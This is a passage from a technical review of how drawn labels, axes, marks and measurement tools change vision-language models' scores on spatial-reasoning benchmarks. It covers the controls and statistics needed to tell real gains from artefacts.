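The paper's headline 20.5% improvement on ScanQA is the relative change from 72.2 to 87.0, while its figures for the other three tests are differences in points. The ScanQA score measures how closely the wording of the model's answers matches reference answers, not the percentage of correct answers, so it can rise if the model just phrases its answers more like the references.

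OpenEQA gives clearer evidence, with gains of 10 to 14 points on over 1,600 questions. GPT-4V did better with eight labelled frames than with 50 unlabelled ones, where it scored 55.3. The navigation gain is much less certain because it comes from 100 attempts. If we treat the two sets of attempts as independent, the true improvement could be from about 1 to 21 points.

Liu and colleagues also tested whether the direction of the camera's movement mattered. Without labels, GPT-4o answered 58.0% of left-right questions correctly when it saw the frames in their original order and 50.4% when it saw them in reverse. With labels, it scored 71.2% in both directions. They ran each question 20 times but used only 50 different questions about 10 scenes, so the exact match is probably partly luck.

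Labelling too many objects lowered GPT-4V's score on ScanQA because the marks covered the picture. The model tended to ignore very small marks, while very large ones hid the objects. Outlining each object helped, but filling it in with a coloured mask hurt. The researchers chose these settings using ScanQA, which may slightly inflate the gains there, and then applied them to the other tests.

The labels contain information that the model didn't have. The tracking program processed the video at a high frame rate, including the frames between the four or eight that the model received. It could follow a chair continuously as the camera turned, whereas the model had to match the chair across large jumps between frames. A higher score is therefore weak evidence that the model got better at matching views. It is better evidence that the model, when given the matches, can do more of the remaining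 work, such as deciding where the door is relative to someone sitting on the sofa.

Some questions only test whether a model can match objects across views, so giving an object the same number in every view would reveal the answer. *VIEW2SPACE* (2026), for example, asks whether the boxed umbrellas in several views are the same umbrella.

The researchers compared their shared labels with ordinary Set-of-Mark numbers and with drawn axes on a single hand-written question, which GPT-4o got right only with the shared labels. A larger test could use the same circles but shuffle the numbers between frames. That would show how much of the gain comes from giving each object the same number in every frame and how much from drawing attention to the main objects.

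Open models needed training before they could use the marks. The researchers trained a LLaVA model on about 1.2 million examples and added shared labels only to the ScanQA portion. On SQA3D, a dataset it had not trained on, the model scored 39.1% with labels, compared with 36.0% for a model trained on the same data without them. When the test images had no labels, the model trained with labels scored 37.2%, keeping more than a third of the gain.

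### Labels in driving scenes

A street often contains several similar vehicles, so descriptions such as "the white van" are unreliable. In *Embodied Scene Understanding for Vision Language Models via MetaVQA*, Wang, Duan and colleagues (2025) put a numbered box around each relevant object in real and simulated driving scenes. A program then generated over four million multiple-choice questions from the objects' known positions. One type of question asks for an object's distance: very close (up to 2 m), close (2–10 m), medium (10–30 m) or far (over 30 m).

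Here is an invented example with those options. A level camera is 1.5 m above a flat road, with a focal length of 1000 pixels and the horizon on row 540. Two white vans, both 2 m tall, are ahead. One is 20 m away, so its wheels touch the road on row 615 and it appears 100 pixels tall. The other is 50 m away, so its wheels are on row 570 and it appears 40 pixels tall.

If an image shows two white vans, one at medium distance and one far away, "How far away is the white van?" has two correct answers. Labeling the nearer van 4 and the farther one 7 removes the ambiguity, because the answer to "How far away is object 4?" can only be medium.

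Suppose the near van is replaced by a white truck 4 m tall, 40 m away at the bottom of a slope, where its wheels are 3 m below the camera. The wheels appear on row 540 + 1000 × 3 / 40 = 615, and the truck is 1000 × 4 / 40 = 100 pixels tall. The number is still 4 and the box covers the same rows, but the correct answer is now "far". To get both versions right, the model has to recognize that the vehicle is a truck or that the road slopes down, and the label gives no information about either.

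The bottom edge of the box marks row 615, but that helps only a model that already has the camera's height and focal length. The same is true of a pixel grid.

Wang and colleagues' results show the same gap between finding a labelled object and understanding where it is. To check whether models could link numbers to objects, they first asked which number was inside a white box. Qwen2-VL, a small open model, got 87.4% of these 467 questions right, but only 41.1% of the spatial questions. InternVL2-8B was worse at finding the labels (70.2%) but better at the spatial questions (47.6%). So trouble reading the labels is unlikely to explain most of the spatial errors.

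Training on MetaVQA raised the spatial scores to 74.0% for Qwen2-VL and 81.3% for InternVL2-8B. The test questions used the same templates and distance ranges as the training questions, so the models may have learned some of the format as well as the geometry.

The researchers also had the models steer a simulated car through 120 scenarios, giving them a newly labelled picture every half second. Qwen2-VL completed 61.5% of the route on average before training and 66.7% after. Always driving straight ahead would have completed 59.2%.

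MetaVQA has no version without labels, so it doesn't measure how much they help. Wang and colleagues use the labels to make the questions clear, assuming that vehicle detection is mostly solved. Many spatial benchmarks use marks in the same way, for example to ask which of two marked points is nearer, but the resulting scores can be fragile (*Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, 2025).

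### Labels on newer models

Picking a numbered label helps a model less if it can write good coordinates itself, so one of the original reasons for using labels has become weaker. In 2023, GPT-4V could hardly write accurate coordinates for a dog in a photograph. *BOP-Refer* (2026) tests GPT-6 Astra, Claude Opus 5.5 and Gemini 4 on giving the position, size and rotation of objects in 3D, in metres and degrees, from a single image.

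Even so, labels can make a large difference. *GUI-Primitives* (Jahin and Parvez, 2026) tested models on computer screenshots, with instructions such as clicking the button to the right of "Save". Each question has two designated candidates, one correct and one that would be correct if the relation were reversed. The models normally had to give click coordinates, but in a further test the researchers labeled the two candidates.

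| Model | Without labels (%) | With both candidates labelled (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 30 | 87 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 22 | 57 |
| OS-Atlas | 10 | 52 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 31 | 40 |

Choosing between two labels at random would give 50%, so the gains for Qwen and OS-Atlas may show only that the models stopped clicking on the wrong part of the screen. GPT-5's 87% is well above chance and shows that it usually interpreted the relation correctly. Claude's improvement wasn't statistically significant, and its 40% is below chance, which suggests that it often did something other than choose between the two labels.

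Jahin and Parvez make clear that the labels give the models the candidates, which the models otherwise have to find themselves. Without labels, 60 to 92% of the models' clicks landed outside both candidates. Screenshots are also flat, so these results don't measure how much labels help with depth.

Newer models may also have had more training on marked images than the LLaVA models of 2024. *OpenSpatial* (2026), a system for generating spatial training data, highlights the object in question when a picture contains several similar ones. *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs* (2026) trains a model to place its own marks before answering. Moving those marks to mirror-image positions lowered most scores to about the level without marks, so the model was relying on the marks' positions and not just benefiting from having something drawn on the picture.

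## Does the overlay reveal an ability or supply the answer?

A model might fail to give a spoon's position in a picture of a kitchen, but answer correctly once someone draws numbered boxes on the picture. It may have already located the spoon and lacked only a way to express the position, or it may have copied coordinates that came with the boxes. The score is the same in both cases, so telling them apart takes a further comparison.

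| Comparison | What the researcher changes | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Same facts, easier to read | The size, contrast or position of the marks | Whether trouble reading the marks lowered the score |
| Structured facts without the image | Gives the geometry as text and removes the picture | What the model can calculate without vision |
| No-image control | Removes the picture and adds nothing | How much of the score comes from guessing |
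| Placebo overlay | Keeps the marks but makes their information useless | Whether any similar marks would have helped |
| Text instead of drawing | Moves the same facts into the prompt | Whether drawing the facts matters |

### The same coordinates with larger labels

*VeriWorld* sets tasks in a 3D game engine, where a program checks whether the model succeeded. In one task, the model has to locate a named object, such as the wooden spoon, in a photorealistic kitchen. The picture contains nine box-shaped markers in a three-by-three grid, and the prompt lists each marker's number and room coordinates. None of the markers starts on the object. The model has up to ten rounds to move them and name the one closest to the object, and it succeeds if that marker is near enough to the object's true position.

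The researchers ran the task with small numbers inside the boxes, then with larger numbers that stood closer to the camera on a contrasting background. Both versions included the table of coordinates. Gemini 3.1 Pro's success rate rose from 0.69 to 0.90 and GPT-5.2's from 0.32 to 0.57. Of the twelve models, nine improved, GPT-4o stayed the same and two got worse. The average rose from 0.23 to 0.33.

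Larger numerals add no facts about the kitchen, so this gain is better evidence of an existing ability than most gains from overlays. The model still had to recognise the spoon and judge which marker was near it, but it didn't have to estimate the marker's position in the room because the table gave it. The result shows that some models can match a visible marker to a row of numbers and reason from those numbers, which is a much more limited ability than measuring a room by eye.

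Each score comes from only 30 to 36 runs. If we treat the two sets of runs as independent, the true gain could be anywhere from about 3 to 39 points for Gemini and 1 to 48 for GPT-5.2.

When the picture had only one marker, nine of the twelve models did worse with a larger, readable number, and the average fell from 0.37 to 0.31. More surprisingly, the average was higher with one marker and a small number (0.37) than with nine markers and readable numbers (0.33). GPT-5.2 scored 0.63 with the one marker and 0.57 with the nine. For some models, then, the larger numbers may mostly have repaired a problem that the crowded display created, much as printing numbers on the puzzle boards offset the damage from the blank margin. Gemini did better with nine readable markers (0.90) than with one (0.77), though that difference could be due to chance.

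### Do only competent models gain?

*VeriWorld* interprets the nine-marker results as showing that readable labels help only models that already have the underlying spatial competence. This is plausible, since a model that can't recognise the spoon gains nothing from knowing which marker is number 7. But the claim is circular if the gain is the only evidence of competence.

Claude Opus 4.5 had the largest gain, from 0.15 to 0.43, although its score with small labels was middling. GPT-5-mini had the second-best score with small labels, 0.53, but fell to 0.47. Someone could say that Claude had a hidden ability and GPT-5-mini didn't, but only after seeing the results.

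The one-marker task roughly measures the same skill separately, because it uses the same objects and doesn't depend on reading the nine numbers. Across the twelve models, scores on that task (with the small number) have a correlation of about 0.19 with the gain from larger labels in the nine-marker task. With so few models, the true correlation could be anywhere from roughly −0.4 to 0.7.

Splitting the models into a better and a worse half is also inconclusive, because Claude Opus 4.5 and Kimi K2.5 tie for sixth place on the one-marker task. With Claude in the better half, that half gains 12 points on average and the worse half 8. With Kimi there instead, the better half gains 9 and the worse half 11. So the data don't support the competence explanation, but they are too noisy to rule it out.

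A proper test would first measure the two skills separately. Researchers could ask each model which marker is nearest to the spoon, then give it a marker's coordinates and an offset in words and ask for the resulting position. If the explanation is right, the models that pass both tests should be the ones that improve with the overlay.

### What success with supplied coordinates proves

Other tasks in *VeriWorld* compare pictures with explicit facts. The picture condition usually also includes some numbers, such as the format of the commands, while the facts-only condition has no picture.

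| Task and model | Picture | Facts only | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fold a cube, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.60 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Fold a cube, Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.02 | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Put an object on a platform, Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.35 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Hit a distant beacon, GPT-5.2 | 0.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Roll a ball over a curved surface, Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.17 | 0.28 | 0.00 |

In BoxFold, the model folds six connected squares into a cube by choosing a hinge and an angle each round. In the picture condition, it gets a text description of the flat layout and must see from images how far the folding has progressed. In the facts-only condition, it gets the current and target coordinates of each face's centre instead of images. Gemini's score of 1.00 in this condition therefore shows that it can plan the folds when it knows where the faces are, but not whether it can see where they are. The 0.40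 gap doesn't measure poor vision alone, because the supplied coordinates also spare the model from working out the target positions.

For the platform task, the picture condition already lists every object's position and size, and the facts-only condition adds colour and shape. Claude's jump from 0.35 to 1.00 suggests that it had mostly failed to tell which listed object was which. Numbered labels on the picture might also solve this problem.

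When the researchers removed the positions, Gemini fell from 0.85 to 0.10 and Claude from 0.34 to 0.00 on matching runs. But the commands still required absolute coordinates, and nothing in the picture showed the origin or the axes. The baseline in *3DAxisPrompt* has the same flaw.

The beacon task has a more informative version of this control. Gemini hit the beacon in 63% of runs when it had pictures, the launch position and the law of motion. When the researchers took away the launch position, the law of motion and several other numbers, it still hit the beacon in 63% of runs. Those numbers were evidently not what its success depended on. (It could still learn from pictures of its earlier shots.)

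The instructions also often differed between conditions. In the same beacon task, GPT-4o went from 0.00 to 0.60 on ten matched runs when the researchers changed only the instructions. Wording could therefore explain part of any difference between pictures and facts.

### Coordinates in the prompt or in the picture

If the same coordinates help equally as text, drawing them has no special benefit. *Abstract 3D Perception for Spatial Intelligence in Vision-Language Models* introduces SandboxVLM, which makes this comparison possible. A video-generation model imagines additional views of the scene, and reconstruction software turns the views into 3D points. The system then represents the relevant objects as boxes and gives the vision-language model pictures of these boxes from new angles. The outside software works only from the original images, so it contributes estimates rather than measurements.

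These are the scores of GPT-5-mini on SAT-Real, a set of 150 questions about movement, direction and perspective:

| Added to the question | Score |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 75.4 |
| Rendered point clouds | 73.7 |
| Text description of how objects are related | 77.0 |
| Rendered points for the relevant objects | 77.0 |
| Imagined views only | 78.7 |
| 3D coordinates of the boxes, as text | 80.8 |
| Pictures of the boxes (the full system) | 84.1 |

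Text coordinates alone account for 5.4 of the 8.7 points gained. The remaining 3.3 points correspond to about five questions, too few to establish that drawing the boxes is better than listing their coordinates. Pictures of raw point clouds led to lower scores than no help, so adding 3D information to a picture doesn't always improve the answers.

With text coordinates, GPT-5-mini mostly stopped using the picture and calculated with vectors instead. In one failure, the question was whether some windows would be to the left or right of a person standing near a table and facing left. The model computed the person's right-hand direction as forward × up, taking up to be (0, 1, 0), and concluded that the windows were on the left. But the windows had a smaller y value than the table, which suggests that y increased downwards in these coordinates. With up as (0, −1, 0), the same calculation puts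 the windows on the right. The model probably had good enough coordinates but didn't know which way the y axis pointed.

Yuan, Kumar and Wang (2026) present a method called GR3D in *Boosting MLLM Spatial Reasoning with Geometrically Referenced 3D Scene Representations*. GR3D reconstructs a room from ordinary images, draws a number on each object it finds, and lists each numbered object's position and size in the prompt. The list doesn't say what the objects are, so the model has to look at the picture to learn, for example, that object 5 is a red chair. Yuan, Kumar and Wang also found it important to state which way is up and whether the coordinate system is right-handed.

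GR3D raised GPT-5's average from 50.3 to 59.8 on VSI-Bench, which asks about videos of rooms, and its accuracy from 55.0% to 66.8% on MindCube, which asks about scenes shown from two to four views. The researchers then varied the method on VSI-Bench:

| Input to GPT-5 | Relative direction | Average of all tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Original images | 42.4 | 50.3 |
| Geometry list, no drawn numbers | 51.3 | 50.3 |
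| Geometry list and camera parameters, no drawn numbers | 42.6 | 48.8 |
| Geometry list and a numbered text description, no images | 51.9 | 53.4 |
| Geometry list and drawn numbers | 69.5 | 59.8 |

The geometry list raised the average only when numbers drawn on the picture linked it to visible objects. GPT-5 could in principle have made that link itself from the camera parameters, but it often got the projection calculations wrong. The list was the same with and without the numbers, so the gain is good evidence that drawing matters here. The comparison did not include drawn numbers without the geometry list. The numbers could help even without coordinates because each object has the same number in every frame, and shared labels helped in the tests described earlier.

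Some of the gain came from questions where GR3D practically supplied the answer. On room-size questions, the prompt states the calculated area, and GPT-5's score rose from 50.7 to 72.1. On object-size questions, its score fell from 68.9 to 62.5. The reconstruction often merged objects or represented them inaccurately, so GPT-5's own estimates were probably more accurate.

### When software does the measuring

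The most extreme form of help is to let other software calculate the answer. Grange and Glantz (2026), in *Seeing Is Not Measuring*, gave Qwen3.5-4B tools that find an object's 3D box, place it in a shared coordinate frame using the known camera positions, and compute distances and directions. The model passes object names to the tools and does no arithmetic itself. The two middle columns below give the percentage of correct answers. Chance is 25.0% for distance and 29.3% for direction. The last column scores numerical estimates from 0 to 1.

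| Setup | Relative distance | Relative direction | Absolute distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question without images | 30.2 | 28.3 | 0.29 |
| Question with images | 39.1 | 25.9 | 0.46 |
| Tools with the best real detector | 67.4 | 73.4 | 0.74 |
| Tools with exact boxes | 92.1 | 80.0 | 0.94 |
| Same tools and exact boxes, run by a script | 94.9 | 100.0 | 0.97 |

The score rises from 39.1% to 92.1%, but replacing the model with a script raises it to 94.9%, so the boxes and the tools provide nearly all of the geometric skill. The first two rows better indicate what the model itself could see. Looking at the images added only 9 points on relative distance, and on direction the model did no better than chance with or without them.

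The 92.1% measures whether a small model can pick the right objects and call the right tools in order. The model answered 23% of direction questions without calling a tool, which helps explain why it scored 80% on them while the script got them all right.

One change to the tools is a cleaner case of elicitation because it gave the model information only about how to use the tools, not about the room. At first, a tool called in the wrong order returned a terse error message, and the model kept repeating the same call. Grange and Glantz rewrote the messages to name the missing step, which raised the absolute-distance score from 0.58 to 0.88 in a test on 80 questions.

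The comparison between images alone and tools isn't perfectly controlled. The model received all 16 video frames without tools, but with tools it received one or two frames that the researchers had selected using the true boxes. Part of the gain from the real detector may therefore come from this selection.

Wrong information can make a model less accurate than no information. With two weaker detectors, the absolute-distance score fell to 0.26 and 0.32, from 0.46 without tools. Giving the camera's lens parameters as text also lowered the score, to 0.17. GPT-6 Astra, as described earlier, estimated depths well when it had camera parameters, so the parameters may hurt only models that can't do the necessary calculation reliably.

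### Scores that survive without the picture

Researchers need to know what a model would score by guessing before they credit its score to vision. DeepSeek-R1's result in *3DAxisPrompt* was probably an accidental control for guessing. The October 2026 block benchmark includes a deliberate control, run on three models.

Without images, all three models answered "3" whenever they were asked to count an object's floors, and 43% of these answers were correct. When asked whether any touching blocks shared a colour, they always gave the same answer and were right 51% of the time. With images, the twelve open models averaged 55.8% and 53.0% on these two tasks, so only a small part of those scores clearly depends on seeing the object.

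The answer format can hide the problem completely. Turning block counting into a multiple-choice question with the correct number always in third place raised the open models' average accuracy by 39 points. Gemma 4 31B scored 100% without any image by choosing the third option every time.

A no-image control can also show that an apparent hidden ability isn't real. In *Decodable Is Not Grounded*, Liao, Shen and colleagues (2026) asked Qwen2.5-VL-7B where one object was relative to another from the camera's viewpoint. It got 59% of above-or-below questions right. They then found a pattern in the model's internal activity that tracked the answer, and amplifying that pattern raised the score to 79%. The improvement looks like evidence of a latent ability that the plain question had failed to bring out.

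But amplifying the same pattern raised the score almost as much when the model was given a blank grey image. The model was strongly biased towards answering "above". It got about 99% of the true "above" cases right but only 40% of the "below" ones. Replacing the picture with a photograph from a different question made almost no difference.

The same test works for overlays. Let S be the score with a given input. Then

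gain that needs the scene = [S(scene with marks) − S(scene)] − [S(marks on grey) − S(grey)]

In Liao and colleagues' experiment, which used amplification instead of marks, this is 20.5 − 19.1 = 1.4 points. For an overlay, the third term is the model's score when it sees the marks on an empty grey background. If the marks include an arrow between two labelled objects, as in Frisoni and colleagues' method, the model could still read "above" from the arrow and answer correctly, and the formula would remove that part of the gain. A number 7 alone on grey would rarely help, so most of the gain from such labels would remain. The formula is less reliable near 0 or 100%, because scores there have little room to change.

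A placebo overlay can test whether the content of the marks matters when the scene is visible, which a grey image can't. The obvious placebo for drawn axes keeps every line and numeral but shuffles the numbers along each axis. If the score rises as much as with the correct numbers, the model isn't using them, and the lines may be helping in some other way. If the score drops below that of the plain picture, the model is reading the numbers and relying on them. Neither of Liu and colleagues' studies of drawn axes included such a control.

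Low scores also need careful interpretation. When asked whether one object was in front of or behind another, Qwen2.5-VL-7B got only 31% right, compared with 45% when a grey image replaced the picture and 50% expected by chance. The model was therefore getting some information from the picture but interpreting it backwards, so the right change to the prompt or training could in principle correct its answers.

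### Information that the answers leave out

The block benchmark provides stronger evidence that a model can have information it doesn't use. One task is to count the blocks of each colour, and an answer is correct only if every count is right. People scored 93.3% and Qwen3.5-27B scored 3.0%.

To find out where the information was lost, the researchers trained a probe, a small separate network that predicts the counts from the image tokens as they enter the language model. After training on 800 objects, the probe gave exactly the right counts for 65.0% of the test objects. The image tokens therefore already contained most of the information needed for the answer when they reached the language model.

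Liao and colleagues' result is a reason to be cautious about this kind of evidence, because their probe could tell "above" from "below" with 94% accuracy although the model's answers on those questions didn't depend on the image. Guessing common answers is unlikely to explain the probe's accuracy here, since always giving the most common set of counts would be right only 1% of the time. But the accuracy also depends on what the probe learns in training. It was still rising as the researchers increased the training set from 200 to 800 objects, and simpler probes trained on 100 objects got at most 3.5%. The 65.0% accuracy shows that the counts are recoverable, but the probe may be doing a good part of the counting.

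Fine-tuning gives more direct evidence about the model. The researchers trained only the language part of Qwen3.5-27B on 800 similar objects, leaving the image encoder unchanged, and its accuracy rose from 3.0% to 68.6%. It is hard to tell how much of this gain came from unlocking an existing skill and how much from teaching a new one. Success on related questions would suggest a general skill, but the results there are mixed. The trained model's accuracy at naming the most common colours from the images was only 35.0%, compared with 74.2% when the researchers gave it its own counts as text. Even for objects the model had counted perfectly, its accuracy from the images was only 40.8%.

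The untrained model could also count when the picture was easier. Shown the same coloured blocks as separate flat tiles, it got 52.4% of the answers exactly right, and most of its errors came from calling a single gold block yellow. The tiles keep the counts the same and are easier to read, but they also remove the need to deal with hidden faces or combine two views.

Adding drawn axes to this task left the models' scores near zero, but training can bring out information that the axes didn't. So an overlay that doesn't raise a score isn't evidence that the information is missing.

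### Marks that the model places itself

If the model decides where the marks go, they don't add anyone else's knowledge of the scene to the image, but the model may still rely on its training or on the software that draws the marks.

SelfMark, the method in *Visual Marking as a Native Reasoning Capability for Multimodal LLMs*, trains a model to predict whether a mark belongs in each image patch. A small network then converts these predictions into the features that the image encoder would produce if the marks were drawn on a blank canvas, and the model processes them alongside the original image. Depending on the task, the marks trace a route through a grid with holes, dot each object to be counted, or follow one curve through a tangle. These tasks are all two-dimensional, so they don't test depth.

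| Marks | Routes solved (%) | Counting error (lower is better) | Curves traced (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model's own | 92.9 | 14.44 | 50.3 |
| Removed | 76.8 | 16.74 | 13.0 |
| Mirrored left to right | 76.3 | 14.41 | 17.4 |
| Correct marks from the dataset | 99.1 | 6.35 | 99.8 |
| Model trained without marks, same location data | 72.6 | 15.00 | 46.0 |

For the routes and curves, the mirrored marks are a placebo overlay because they look similar to the real marks but are in the wrong places. They were little or no better than no marks. Mirroring did no harm to counting, but it also left the number of dots at 36. A placebo has to destroy the information the question depends on, so a placebo for counting would have to change the number of dots.

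Removing the marks from a model trained to use them exaggerates their value. On the curves, this cut accuracy from 50.3% to 13.0%, but a separate model with the same training on locations scored 46.0% without ever using marks. The marked model had learned to depend on its marks, even though a model could do nearly as well without them. The routes are better evidence for marking, since the marked model scored 92.9% on them and the model trained without marks scored 72.6%.

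A correct route mark is the solution to the route question, so the 99.1% score with correct marks mostly shows that the model can read an answer from the picture. The trained model scored 92.9% without any help with locations during the test, so that score does reflect its own ability. It isn't evidence of the same ability in the original Qwen2.5-VL-7B, which solved 7.5% of the routes and had not learned to make these marks.

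Code tools let a model draw without special training. In *VeriWorld*, a model playing billiards could preview a shot as a line on the table and revise it up to three times before shooting. The success rate rose for nine of eleven models, and Gemini Flash's doubled from 0.40 to 0.80, though each score comes from only 30 balls. The line revealed nothing hidden about the table, but the game engine did some of the spatial work by converting the model's chosen angle into a direction in the picture. The model also got more chances to think. Allowing the same number of revisions without showing the line would separate the effect of the line from that of the extra chances to think.

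In *RVLM-X*, Palnitkar, Kurdydyk and Lin (2026) let GPT-6-luna write code to zoom into a large image, put numbered points on it and measure distances and bearings between pixels. On computer-generated maps, this raised accuracy from 19.7% for a single look to 71.4%. The crucial map codes were only 3.4 pixels high at the size the model first saw, so much of the gain must come from zooming. The full system also allows up to 60 model calls per question and votes among three attempts. Palnitkar and colleagues didn't isolate the effect of the drawn points.

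The 71.4% is therefore a score for GPT-6-luna together with its tools. The model chose where to look and what to measure, and the code did the measuring. On a map with a printed scale, a distance in pixels converts directly into kilometres. In a photograph of a room, it doesn't convert directly because depth is ambiguous. A model using these tools there would have to estimate depth itself or call depth software.

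## What counts as a stable gain

An overlay can raise a score by luck, even if it adds no information about the scene. Its colour may happen to suit one model, or the test questions may happen to favour it. A stable gain is an improvement that persists across new test items, repeated runs and harmless changes of marker style. Hardly any of the experiments described so far checked for all three.

### Sixteen ways to draw the same mark

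The main evidence on marker style comes from *Visually Prompted Benchmarks Are Surprisingly Fragile*, a December 2025 study of nine models. It uses two tasks with questions about marked points. In the relative depth task, the model says which of two marked points is closer to the camera. In the correspondence task, the model sees a reference point in one picture and picks the point in a second picture that shows the same part of an object.

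Both tasks come from BLINK, a popular benchmark of visual questions that people can answer at a glance. BLINK has only about 100 questions for each task, so the researchers built VPBench from two larger datasets. VPBench contains 35,088 marked images, which cover roughly 2,100 questions with the marks drawn in every style.

The default style is a small red circle with its label above it. Each of the 16 alternatives changes one feature, such as the colour, shape, size of the circle or text, or position of the label. These are some of the results for correspondence on VPBench. The first column of numbers is accuracy with the default style, and the others show the change from it in points.

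| Model | Default (%) | Blue | Largest circle | Smaller text | Label on the right |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65.0 | −2.1 | +1.4 | +1.9 | −1.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.8 | −4.0 | +1.5 | +0.6 | −1.5 |
| Llama 4 Scout | 57.9 | +0.1 | +2.7 | −17.1 | −4.1 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 54.8 | −0.1 | +1.8 | −6.0 | −2.0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 49.8 | −0.9 | −0.6 | −1.0 | −4.4 |
| GPT-4o | 46.4 | −2.1 | +1.4 | −2.6 | −4.4 |
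| InternVL3-8B | 36.9 | −2.6 | +2.4 | −10.3 | −1.6 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 36.3 | −1.1 | +0.9 | −7.2 | −3.8 |
| Gemma 3-4B | 30.7 | −1.5 | +0.5 | −1.2 | −3.7 |

The paper reports swings of up to 21 points on the same images and questions. For correspondence on VPBench, the largest change from the default is a 17.1-point drop for Llama 4 Scout with smaller text. The most likely reason is that some models couldn't read the small labels. If so, the change wasn't harmless, because those models could no longer use the labels to identify the points.

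Without the small-text style, no model moves more than one place in the ranking, and the largest change is 6.1 points. That is much smaller than 21 points but still larger than some of the gains researchers have credited to overlays.

No style was best for all nine models. GPT-4.1 did best with the default, Qwen3-VL-8B and Gemma with yellow circles, and InternVL3-8B with a fairly large circle. But the largest circle raised eight of the nine scores, and putting the label on the right lowered all nine. Some styles are probably worse in general, perhaps because the label covers something useful or sits too close to another point.

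In the relative depth task, changing the mark's size or the label's position usually had more effect than changing the mark's colour or shape. Colour could still change which model came first. Llama 4 Scout beat Gemini 2.5 Flash when the circles were red, but Gemini 2.5 Flash came first when they were blue.

All nine models date from 2024 or 2025, so current models may be more or less sensitive than this.

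### When one question changes the ranking

The researchers also show how someone could move a model up or down a leaderboard by choosing the marker style. Their example uses InternVL3-8B, a small open model, on BLINK's relative depth questions. Every score in the example is a multiple of 1/85, so the percentages can be converted back to numbers of correct answers.

| Style | InternVL3-8B | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Rank of InternVL3-8B |
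|---|---|---|---|
| Default | 65 of 85 | 66 of 85 | 4 |
| Larger text | 66 of 85 | 65 of 85 | 3 |
| Square instead of circle | 54 of 85 | 72 of 85 | 8 |

With larger text, InternVL3-8B overtakes Gemini 2.5 Pro because each model's total changes by one answer. That is no evidence that the style matters. The square cost InternVL3-8B eleven correct answers, which is much harder to dismiss. (The paper's introduction says that the square lifts InternVL3-8B above Gemini 2.5 Pro, but its own table shows the opposite.)

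A score of 65 out of 85 is compatible with a true accuracy between about 66% and 84%. The default scores of the models ranked second to eighth all fall within that range, so the ranking mostly doesn't show which of these models is better, however the marks are drawn.

To see how much the choice of questions matters, the researchers drew 1,000 random sets of 100 questions from VPBench and ranked the models on each. The rankings changed a great deal from set to set. This is about what the arithmetic predicts. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in a score, is

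standard error = √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the accuracy and n the number of questions. At 50% accuracy on 100 questions, it is 5 points. Gemini 2.5 Pro leads Gemini 2.5 Flash by only 1.2 points on correspondence, so on a random set of 100 questions it would come out ahead only about 60% of the time.

The rankings were steadier on MME, a more conventional benchmark of questions about images. The researchers attribute this partly to higher accuracy. At 90% accuracy, the standard error is 3 points instead of 5. Visually prompted tests are therefore unstable partly because they are hard, and a hard test with no marks on its images would be unstable for the same reason.

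JPEG compression could change the rankings too. The researchers saved the same images at quality levels of 70, 80 and 90, where people can hardly see a difference, and compared the results with the default. The rankings shifted considerably on BLINK's depth questions, while MME had only one reversal. But the researchers reported ranks here instead of accuracy, which makes small changes look large. With the default marks, five of the nine models were within two answers of each other on BLINK, so a single changed answer could reorder them.

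Feng, Lian and colleagues explain in their blog post about the study, *Visually Prompted Tasks are Fragile*, that they found this effect by accident. They were getting different results from each other even at temperature 0, a setting meant to make a model's answers repeatable, because their computers used different compression settings or different low-level code for running the models. They also say that larger test sets greatly reduce the ranking changes caused by compression.

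It makes sense to keep the image format fixed when comparing overlays. *VLM-RobustBench*, which tested 15 models with 49 kinds of image distortion, found that mild resizing or slight blur can lower accuracy more than strong noise or compression. If a program saves the marked image at a different size from the original, the comparison also includes the effect of resizing.

### What the ratio R measures

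To separate the effect of marker style from the luck of the questions, the study uses a paired bootstrap. It works like this:

1. From a test of N questions, draw N at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some questions will appear twice or more and others not at all.
2. Calculate the model's accuracy on this draw with the default style and with an alternative style.
3. Subtract one from the other.
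4. Repeat many times and look at the middle 95% of the differences.

If that range excludes zero, the researchers count the style's effect as significant. The method is called paired because every draw uses the same questions for both styles. An unusually hard draw lowers both scores, so its effect mostly cancels out in the difference.

Every model had at least one style with a significant effect, but that alone isn't very strong evidence. If all 16 styles were equivalent and the tests independent, a model would have a 56% chance of at least one false positive at the usual 5% level. But chance can't plausibly explain losses of 10 or 17 points on about a thousand questions.

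The study also defines a ratio for comparing the two sources of variation:

R = average over styles of Var(difference from default) / Var(default accuracy)

Both variances are calculated across the bootstrap draws. The researchers take an R of 1 or more to mean that changing the style affects accuracy at least as much as drawing a new sample of questions, but the formula measures something slightly different.

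Suppose a style changes whether the answer is right on a share q of the questions, and the overall accuracy changes by Δ. For each question, the difference is 1, 0 or −1, and its variance is q − Δ². The variance of the default score on one question is p(1 − p). The number of questions cancels out, leaving

R = average over styles of (q − Δ²) / p(1 − p)

A model might have 50% accuracy. If one style turns 13% of its answers from right to wrong and another 13% from wrong to right, the score doesn't change, and R is 0.26 / 0.25, or 1.04. If another style turns 17% from right to wrong and corrects none, the score falls by 17 points, and R is (0.17 − 0.029) / 0.25, or about 0.56. The style that leaves the score unchanged has almost twice the R of the one that lowers it. R reflects how many individual answers change, which can be many even when the score stays the same.

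R also needs a baseline. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than a hundred thousand pairs of models and found a rule of thumb that amounts to R ≈ 1 for two different models of similar accuracy. The formula Wang fits to these results gives about the same value for two runs of one model on the same questions, if the model samples its answers at a typical nonzero temperature. At temperature 0, a repeat run should change far fewer answers. An R of 1 could therefore mean a strong effect of style or none, depending on the temperature.

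Running the default style twice would settle this. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) includes a similar check, called a null test, which compares two samples from the same model, so any difference must be noise. The equivalent for an overlay is to send the unmarked pictures through the model twice and count the answers that change.

### The best of sixteen useless styles

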